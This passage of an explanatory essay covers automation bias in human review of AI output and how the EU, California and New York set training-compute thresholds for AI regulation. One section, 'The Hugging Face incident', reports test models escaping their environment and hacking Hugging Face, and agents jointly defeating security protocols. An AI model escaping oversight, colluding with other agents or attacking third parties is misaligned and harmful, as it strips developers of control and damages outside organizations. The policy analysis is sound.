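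A steeper fall in the catch rate could cancel the gain. In the earlier refund example, the agent's error rate fell from 2% to 0.5% while the catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, so uncaught errors per 1,000 reviewed refunds fell only from 4 to 3. If the catch rate had fallen to 10%, uncaught errors would have risen to 4.5. Finding a weapon in a crowded picture is a different task from checking a refund, so the laboratory percentages can't be applied directly to refunds. But a company that measured its catch rate when errors were common should expect a lower rate now that errors are rarer.

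### Relying on the machine

Seeing the machine's recommendation can also mislead reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%. Most of them could presumably have classified more of those images correctly without the suggestions.

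Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to remove the effect. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave written cases and advice from a language model to doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. One group received sound advice throughout, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second.

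Reviewers may also check less when they expect the system to be good. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) reports an experiment in which 181 recruiters received AI recommendations of differing quality for assessing job applications. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, and their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI. This is one experiment, and in most settings better recommendations surely help on balance. But it suggests that an improving system can lower the catch rate in two ways, by making errors rarer and by giving reviewers a reason to trust it. Both effects apply to people who approve the actions of AI agents.

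The Allegheny staff, who rejected 43% of mistaken flags, are a partial exception. They had their own information from the phone call and the family's records. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had only the image, which the machine had also analyzed. A reviewer who has information the system lacks is probably more useful than one who repeats its work.

### Keeping reviewers effective

The most obvious remedy is to send reviewers fewer false alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were later classified as clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and brought it back with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75%, and doctors accepted it better. If the new criteria kept every important alert, the share of alerts that mattered rose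 from about one in 12 to about one in three. The paper gives no figures on whether important alerts were lost or whether fewer patients came to harm, so the evidence is encouraging but limited.

Before raising a threshold to reduce alert volume, an organization should look for alerts that fire unnecessarily. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that told doctors to verify a new patient's medication list. It fired whenever a doctor opened the list before the pharmacist had finished. Having the pharmacist finish first would remove those alerts without hiding any real problem.

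To reduce over-reliance, an organization can have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the system's output. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested such designs, which they called cognitive forcing, and found that people accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions than when they were only given explanations, but liked the designs less. Caseworkers in Allegheny's original procedure similarly made a recommendation before they ran the tool.

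Overriding a flag should take reviewers about as much effort as accepting it. In Allegheny, a supervisor had to document the reasons for closing a report with a mandatory flag, but not for accepting the flag. Some staff told researchers they were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing. Such a rule is reasonable if missed cases are much worse than false alarms, but it makes a low override rate poor evidence that the flags are right.

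Organizations can insert test cases so that reviewers encounter errors more often. Airports use software that projects pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and then tells screeners whether they noticed. In the laboratory, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short bursts of work with many targets and immediate feedback kept people alert during later stretches with few targets and no feedback. The drawback is more false alarms, because people who have just seen many targets are more willing to report one.

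The 2005 miss rates can be used to estimate roughly whether adding test cases is worthwhile. If 1,000 escalated cases contain 10 errors, adding 100 test cases with errors raises the share of errors to 10%. The reviewer would then catch 8.4 of the 10 real errors instead of 7. That is one more real error for every 71 test cases, compared with one for every 143 cases in ordinary review, so by this estimate adding test cases takes fewer reviews per additional error caught than expanding review at the same rate.

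Test cases also let an organization measure the catch rate, which it would otherwise have to guess. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 test cases, the catch rate for such cases is probably between about 66% and 90%. That range is too wide to compare two good reviewers, but it would reveal a fall from 80% to 40%. The test cases have to resemble the system's real mistakes, including the subtle ones, and reviewers must not be able to recognize them as tests. If a team only inserts refunds with an extra zero, it won't learn how well its reviewers catch other mistakes.

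## How AI laws set their training-compute thresholds

The thresholds described so far apply to payments, orders or alerts, and an organization can learn from thousands of past cases when setting them. Training-compute thresholds apply to AI models, and very few models had been trained with close to the chosen amounts of compute when governments set the thresholds. Legislators had little evidence of what such models might do, but they could tell fairly well which companies each threshold would affect.

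### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It measures how much work is done, not how fast. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has traveled.

Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) takes part in about two operations while the model makes a prediction. It takes part in about four more while the training software works out how to adjust it. This gives the usual approximation:

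training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25, but about an eighth of the 10^26 in California's law.

The formula counts every parameter as used for every token, but a "mixture of experts" model uses only some of its parameters for each token. If the model above used 40 billion of its 200 billion parameters for each token, training would take about 2.4 × 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds.

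A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of that speed for 30 days, perform about 1.04 × 10^25 operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept either method if the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. The Commission allows this margin partly because developers have to make the estimate before the main training run begins. A developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith may end up using 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, so it has to keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if it is going to cross.

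### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI set the first compute threshold to take effect anywhere. Companies had to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations and show how they had tested them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, had no compute threshold, and lawmakers added one of 10^25 operations during the negotiations.

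*Beyond FLOPs*, an article by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, says that neither government explained why it chose its number over the other's. The Commission aims to cover the most advanced models, and it has also said that models above 10^25 could pose systemic risks and that nobody yet understands their capabilities well enough. This concern about risk is a reasonable argument for looking more closely at such models, but it would support many other numbers equally well.

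The thresholds probably depended more on which models already existed. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, the leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The EU's threshold therefore covered GPT-4, while the US threshold was above every known model and would apply only to a later generation. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the compute used for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, the tenfold difference between the thresholds equals about a year and a half of growth.

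In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Clark estimated the cost of renting enough chips to reach each threshold. Assuming $2 an hour per chip and 40% efficiency, he got $6.9 million for 10^25 and $69 million for 10^26. Adding 50% for bugs and failed runs brought these to about $10 million and $100 million. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of 10^25 higher, at tens of millions of euros. Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run but many had spent more than $10 million, probably including France's Mistral. He predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which both thresholds would affect, so he knew the costs well but also had a stake in the rules.

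The clearest sign of a judgment about danger is the US order's separate threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It was 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. But a US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI, in effect since January 2025, bans certain deals at 10^25 operations in general and at 10^24 for biological models, which is only ten times lower. The two rules have different purposes, but the ratios would probably be closer if officials had measured how biological danger rises with compute.

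The Commission has documented a different threshold much better. Its guidelines treat a model as "general-purpose", and so subject to the AI Act's basic duties, if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10^23 operations to train. The Act suggests that models with at least a billion parameters qualify. To convert that size into compute, the Commission looked at eight widely used models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. They had taken between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations to train, and the largest model had taken the fewest. The Commission had first proposed a lower threshold, based partly on smaller training runs, but raised it after deciding that the law should not cover those models, which universities and nonprofits had built for research. It therefore chose which models to cover and then looked for a number that would cover them. This is a legitimate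 way to set a threshold if the list of models is sensible, but it provides no evidence about harm.

The US figure outlasted the order that introduced it. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the order's numbers were supposed to apply only until officials had consulted further. California and New York later put 10^26 into their own laws. When Anthropic endorsed California's bill, it called the number "an acceptable starting point" but added that it might not cover some powerful models.

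### What crossing the number triggers

In the EU, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has to test it, including with adversarial attacks; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model from theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, open-source developers are exempt from some basic duties unless their model poses systemic risk.

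On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million for violations (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office plans to rely mainly on technical discussions with developers and use its formal powers when discussions fail, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*.

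California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies some duties to every developer above 10^26 operations and adds more for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. The table shows New York's RAISE Act as the legislature passed it in 2025. The governor signed it that December after negotiating amendments that bring it closer to California's law, including a $500 million revenue test. It takes effect in January 2027.

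| Law | Training compute | Company size | Harm that defines the risk | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Any | No figure; a "significant impact" on the EU market | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Any; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Publish transparency reports and report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments |
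| New York RAISE Act, as passed | More than 10^26 at a compute cost above $100 million, or distilled from such a model | No revenue test | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Safety and incident-reporting duties |

Illinois has since enacted a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

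The figures for deaths and damage determine which risks a covered developer has to assess, not which models a law covers. No legislature has published a calculation linking 10^26 operations to the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage specified in the same law.

The revenue test is easier to justify with the cost rule, because a large company can absorb compliance costs more easily. But revenue is a poor guide to what a company can build. The legal definition, given by the California Department of Technology, counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliated companies. A new company that has raised $2 billion from investors but earned only $50 million is therefore not a "large" developer, even if it trains the most powerful model.

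New York's original combination of compute and cost had a different weakness. A model had to exceed both limits, and computing keeps getting cheaper. Clark estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations without any failures already cost less than $100 million in 2024. As prices fell further, the dollar limit would have determined which models the law covered, and the compute needed to reach it would have risen every year without legislators voting on the change.

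### Contesting the EU's presumption

A developer contesting the EU's presumption bears the burden of proof and usually has to show that its model lacks "high-impact capabilities". The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the guidelines, the developer should provide actual or predicted benchmark results, and the Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's size, architecture and training data.

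The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a developer at 1.1 × 10^25 has a better case than one at 5 × 10^25. It won't accept an argument that safeguards have made a capable model safe, because the stricter rules are meant to ensure that safeguards are assessed and maintained.

A developer that contests the presumption must still meet its duties until the Commission tells it that it has accepted the arguments, and has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission designates a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer has to wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

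The guidelines state that "high-impact" does not refer to a fixed level of capability. As the best models improve, a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations falls further behind them, and its developer has a stronger case that it is not high-impact. The right to contest therefore has some of the same effect as raising the threshold, but it is less efficient, since each developer has to assemble evidence and comply with the rules while it waits. California's 10^26 threshold is part of a definition, so a developer above it can't become exempt by showing that its model is less capable than the best ones.

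### What counts as training compute

People who estimate training compute usually count only the final pre-training run, in which a model learns general abilities from a large amount of data. The AI Act also counts compute used in all other activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before release. The guidelines give examples of what a developer must include when checking its total against the 10^25 threshold.

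| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Safety tests and other evaluations |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training a larger model that "teaches" this one |
| | Research and failed experiments that only teach the staff something |
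| | Training separate models that score this model's answers |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model produces for training. The rule on discarded data can greatly change how much compute is counted. Suppose a developer uses a model with 200 billion parameters to write 10 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth, and trains a model of the same size on it. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 4 × 10^24 operations in total. Training on the trillion tokens it keeps takes only 1.2 × 10^24 operations. If the developer could leave out the discarded text, the compute counted for writing would fall to 4 × 10^23 operations.

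Under the rule on combined weights, a developer that trains two models with 6 × 10^24 operations each and averages them cannot report the compute for only one. The total is 1.2 × 10^25 operations, so the combined model is above the threshold.

The rules are more lenient for distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. The developer has to count the compute used to generate those outputs if they are private, but not the compute used to train the larger model. Suppose a 500-billion-parameter model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations generates a trillion tokens for a smaller model. That adds 10^24 operations to the smaller model's total. If the smaller model's own training takes 3 × 10^24, the total is 4 × 10^24, less than half the threshold, although the smaller model may have learned many of the larger one's abilities. New York's bill addressed this by explicitly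 covering models distilled from a frontier model.

The compute used to update a model also counts toward the threshold. The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of pre-training as work on the same model. If a developer releases a model at 8 × 10^24 and later improves it with another 3 × 10^24, the model crosses the threshold while it is on the market. California also adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications to that of the original run.

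When a company modifies another developer's model, EU rules give it a developer's legal duties only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, the company could use up to 2 × 10^25, twice the EU threshold, without taking on those duties. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, an earlier draft set a fixed threshold for modifying systemic-risk models, a third of 10^25. The AI Office believed that no existing modification reached even that lower amount, so the rule was a precaution against much larger modifications in the future.

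A threshold set as a fraction of the original model's training compute keeps small companies that adapt large models out of the rules, but it allows more additional training as the original model gets bigger. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have treated a model as new once someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Under SB 53, a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, so a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model is not covered.

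### How governments can change the number

The Commission can change the EU threshold through a delegated act, secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the AI Act, though the European Parliament and the member states can object. It could also add thresholds or other measures, such as benchmarks. Article 51, as published on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the number when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware.

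Those two developments can be reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 operations three years later using a sixteenth of the compute, so a threshold meant to mark a fixed level of ability would have to fall to about 6 × 10^23. But if the compute used in leading training runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold meant to include only the leaders would have to rise to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27. The two results differ by a factor of at least a thousand, though these rates may not have held since 2024. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, which is a reason to choose a higher threshold. Someone who thinks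 a model that was dangerous in 2023 is still dangerous would want a lower one.

California's legislature kept the power to change the number for itself. The Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year and send its recommendations to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. It collected public comments until June 2026. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* sets out what the department has to consider:

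- thresholds in international standards and federal rules, matching a federal definition where that fits the law's purposes
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training or release that the law will cover it
- how simple that determination is
- whether outsiders can verify it

These criteria support keeping compute as the measured quantity, since a developer can estimate it in advance. Compute is harder to verify, because outsiders rarely know how many chips a developer used or for how long. None of the criteria covers how much harm a different threshold would prevent, although the department must also consider scientific evidence more generally.

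In Europe, pressure to change the threshold began before the rules for these models took effect. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In October, its research arm published six reports on how to classify models, including one on compute thresholds, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

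LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from early 2026 that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note gave lower priority to the other criteria for systemic risk, such as a model's number of users. If the Commission raises the threshold before it has developed those criteria, it will be able to catch a dangerous model below the new threshold only through individual decisions.

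Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, and that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. Clark had predicted roughly this two years earlier. Bertuzzi saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. A developer that has already paid to comply at 10^25 may prefer that the threshold not change.

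The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, mostly to give companies more time to comply with the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend or delay the duties for general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) does not list the compute threshold among the main changes. The Commission therefore began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models in August with the threshold that negotiators had chosen in 2023, while describing it as under review.

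## Whether training compute identifies the models that need scrutiny

Regulators use a compute threshold to decide which AI models to examine. This can produce false alarms (harmless models above the threshold) and missed cases (dangerous models below it). Nobody can count either kind of error yet, because no model is known to have caused harm on the scale that California's law describes. The debate over these thresholds is therefore mostly about how closely compute tracks what a model can do, and whether another quantity would track it better.

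### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the most suitable metric for identifying models that need scrutiny. They rely on scaling laws, which are observed correlations between more training compute and smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable. People can do more damage by misusing a more capable model, and more people come to depend on it, so a failure affects more of them.

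Training compute is easy to calculate and known in advance, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Developers have a reason not to dodge the threshold by cutting compute, since doing so usually produces a weaker model. Because compute is expensive, developers with little money fall below a high threshold.

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use compute as a first filter, not as the only basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Developers above the threshold would have to report and test their models, and the test results would determine any further safeguards. Under the cost rule, this favors a fairly low threshold. If crossing it only triggers a notification and some tests that a careful developer would run anyway, a false alarm does little harm, while a missed model may escape attention altogether. According to the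 news article *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*, Bommasani and colleagues also accept compute as a cheap first screen, but they consider early risk evaluations and a model's effects after release essential.

Outsiders could verify compute, but regulators have so far made little use of this. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that existing rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Cloud companies' billing records could provide a check, but they don't cover developers that own their chips. If a developer rents from several companies, each company's records show only part of the total.

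### How capability grows below a threshold

The AI researcher Sara Hooker published a well-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), she called them shortsighted because the link between training compute and risk is unstable and because a model's abilities depend partly on how people use it. Heim and Koessler agree that the link is imperfect, but they expect it to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust.

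As algorithms improve, training a model with a given ability takes less compute, so models with that ability gradually fall below a fixed compute threshold. Developers seek these efficiency gains whether or not a law exists, so it makes little sense to treat them as evasion.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a large model's answers, is a smaller problem when one company owns both models. The large model has probably crossed the threshold already, so the regulator knows the company and can ask about the small one. If a different company buys access to the large model and trains a small model on its answers, the regulator may never find out about the small model.

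Users can also make a model more capable by using more compute when they run it. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 20% of attempts, and a test program can recognize a correct answer. With ten independent attempts, it solves about 89% of such problems, even though its training compute hasn't changed. Ansari gives a hypothetical example of an ability that needs 10^26 training operations if the model answers once, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can try repeatedly or reason for longer. Repeated attempts help much less when nobody can easily tell a right answer from a wrong one. None of the threshold rules that Ansari examined imposes duties based on the compute used to run a model. A law couldn't simply add that compute to the training total, because most of it is used after release and depends on what customers do.

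Improvements made after the main training run also make compute a less reliable guide to which models need scrutiny. Heim and Koessler recommended excluding the compute used for them, partly because it usually added only about 1% to the total. But they also cite estimates that such improvements can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations and improved with another 1% has a total of 5.05 × 10^24, about half the EU threshold, yet it may perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 or more. The EU and California count this later training, but doing so would barely change the total here. Counting it matters more for developers that now use a large part of their compute for that stage.

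### How many models the thresholds cover

A first filter also has to leave the regulator with a manageable number of models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. The April 2025 counts in the table are based on Epoch AI's estimates for publicly available models.

| Training compute | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% range |
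|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| More than 10^26 | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning start with the total compute that the world will use for AI. They combine two estimates of its annual growth, 3.4-fold from one source and 6.3-fold from historical training data, and give the first three times as much weight, which produces about 4.1-fold. They then assume that developers will use 40% of this compute to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. They divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of training compute.

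As a simplified example of how shares of compute translate into a number of models, suppose developers use 10^28 operations in a year to train models for release, and the largest model takes 20% of that, or 2 × 10^27. Models within a factor of ten of the largest together account for 90% of the total, or 9 × 10^27. If they average 6 × 10^26 operations each, there are 15 of them.

If every quantity in this example grew fourfold, there would still be 15 models within a factor of ten of the largest, but more of the smaller ones would pass any fixed threshold. In Kumar and Manning's full forecast, the number of new models above a fixed threshold also rises every year, while a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run so far would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year.

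A relative threshold like this would keep a regulator's workload fairly steady, but developers would find it harder to plan for, because whether a model is covered would depend on the size of a competitor's training run, which the competitor may keep secret. The threshold would also release a model from scrutiny when a competitor built a larger one, even if the first model was as dangerous as before.

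The forecast includes some models that the law will not cover, such as those available only in China, and the EU may not treat image and video generators as general-purpose models. It probably also misses some models that exceed 10^25, because Epoch's database includes only notable ones. The prediction for 10^25 fits Bertuzzi's report in April 2026 that tens of models were about to cross that threshold. The prediction for 10^26 is more doubtful, because it assumes that the best-funded developers will keep using their growing compute for much larger training runs.

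### Frontier models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. Outsiders usually have to estimate the compute used to train commercial models, so a statement from inside a leading developer is unusually good evidence. It suggests that by 2026, a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer separated frontier models from the rest.

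It also makes a higher EU threshold look less attractive. Ansari's paper on hardware cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. If the Commission did this, some of the most capable models could fall below the threshold and no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission could still designate them individually, but it would have to identify them first. The number of models that fall below the threshold also depends on how compute is counted, because a developer that counts only its main training run will get a lower figure than the EU's method gives.

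A relative threshold might have the same problem. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) associates the leading frontier models with about 10^27 operations. If the largest training run used that many operations, a threshold at a tenth of it would be 10^26 and would miss the Claude models that McCandlish described.

McCandlish's statement reflects one company's experience, and other developers may still need more compute to reach the same level. Compute also still matters, since a model trained with 10^23 operations is very unlikely to be at the frontier. But the range in which compute is a poor guide to capability has widened and now includes California's threshold.

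### The dispute over a federal threshold of 10^25

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that US bills have often set a high training-compute threshold. In late 2026, politicians and developers began to argue about a proposed federal safety law with a lower threshold of 10^25. Anthropic supports the lower threshold because, according to McCandlish's statement, a federal threshold of 10^26 would leave out most of the Claude models of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for federal legislation because of risks including biological attacks and loss of human control over AI.

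David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November. He argued that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, so the law would also cover smaller firms and independent developers with less capable systems. Large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily, so the law might protect them from competition.

Sacks is right that fixed costs fall harder on small developers. At Clark's 2024 prices, training a model with 10^25 operations costs about $10 million and one with 10^27 about $1 billion. A $1 million safety program would add 10% to the first and 0.1% to the second. If the law required only a notification and a standard set of tests, the cost might be closer to $50,000, or 0.5% of the smaller budget. These compliance costs are hypothetical, but they show that how serious the objection is depends on what developers above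 the threshold have to do. The law would probably affect few independent developers, since few can spend $10 million on a training run, unless it also covered people who modify existing models.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the threshold, as a large company that could afford to comply with the rules. But the lower threshold would cover most of its own recent models, which a threshold of 10^26 would exempt. Its position doesn't reveal much about its motives, since it would presumably gain more from a low threshold if it wanted to burden smaller competitors, but more from a high one if it only wanted to avoid regulation.

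Both sides could accept a law that imposes light duties at 10^25 and heavier ones on developers that spend a lot or whose models do well on dangerous tasks. Such a law would also match Heim and Koessler's view of what a compute threshold is for.

### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI itself disclosed the hack, but no California rule required it to, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

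Accounts differ on why the law didn't apply. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or evaluation, which implies that the problem was their stage of development. The text of the law points to a different reason. The National Law Review explains that all frontier developers must report safety incidents within 15 days, or faster in urgent cases. But SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" as one of only four things:

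- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

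The hack is not known to have injured anyone or caused anything close to $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't fit the first three definitions. The fourth comes closest, because the models did get around OpenAI's controls. But a breakout doesn't necessarily involve deception, and the state would also have to show that the breakout materially increased catastrophic risk.

None of the four definitions requires the model to be public. Another part of SB 53 also covers unreleased models, because it requires developers to report assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law therefore seems to have excluded the hack because it didn't meet the definition of an incident, not because the models were unreleased. The two models might also have been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, in which case the law wouldn't have treated them as frontier models. Even so, a lower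 compute threshold alone would probably not have made OpenAI report the hack.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes producing evidence as one of SB 53's main aims. Given that aim, it makes little sense to require deaths or injuries before a company has to report. Serious disasters are rare, so regulators will learn mostly from near misses, and reporting is a small burden on a developer compared with what the state might learn. OpenAI proposed adding conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information to the incidents companies must report. This addition would cover the Hugging Face hack without requiring a minimum number of injuries.

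Governor Newsom ordered a review of the state's AI laws in September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat their developers' security protocols. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends broader incident reporting and independent testing during training as well as after release. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), one supporter, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, says the report also calls for fixing the scope of existing state laws. So the state appears to want to change both what counts as an incident and which companies and models the law covers.

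### Alternatives to compute

Any measure that replaces compute has to pass the same tests: outsiders can check it, it is available early enough, and it matches the risk well.

| Trigger | Can outsiders check it? | When is it available? | What does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Partly, from chip rental records | Before training | Efficient and distilled models |
| Company revenue | Yes, from audited accounts | After the year ends | Well-funded companies with few sales |
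| Spending on AI research | Partly | While the company is spending | Capable models that were cheap to build |
| Number of users | Partly, from the company's records | After release | Unreleased models, and misuse by a few people |
| Benchmark scores | Yes, with access to the model | After at least some training | Abilities that nobody tests |
| A company's own capability thresholds | Barely | At any time | Whatever the company leaves out |

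Revenue is the easiest measure to check, but legislators chose it to protect small companies rather than to find dangerous models. According to a California Assembly analysis, a committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53 to avoid over-burdening startups. The threshold had risen to $500 million by the time of a later Assembly analysis.

Research spending is a better measure than revenue because a company has to spend money before it has a powerful model, while revenue comes afterwards, if at all. Under the change proposed in California's November report, a large investment in AI research could qualify a company as a large developer regardless of its revenue. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers, supports this change. The proposed ballot initiative *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* lists $500 million a year for research and development,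 alongside measures such as capital raised and number of staff. Such a rule has to define AI research, because a company could otherwise classify part of its computing bill as the cost of serving customers.

Unlike a compute threshold, a company-level trigger also lets a law cover all of a qualifying company's models, including efficient ones, distilled ones and those it never releases. This would bring in the Claude models below 10^26 without lowering the compute threshold for everyone else. It wouldn't help with a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. The California Legislature acknowledged this gap in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which says that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may require further legislation.

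According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), a California bill introduced in December 2026 targets the five fastest-moving AI labs instead of using a fixed size threshold. It would limit the share of computing power they may devote to AI that improves itself. Choosing a fixed number of companies keeps the state's workload predictable, but the sixth-fastest lab may be just as dangerous as the fifth. The state would also have to measure how fast each lab is moving, which may be harder than measuring compute.

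The number of users measures how many people a failure could affect. It would be a reasonable trigger for duties about reliability or misinformation, but a poor one for the kind of risk the July incident revealed, because the models that hacked Hugging Face had no public users.

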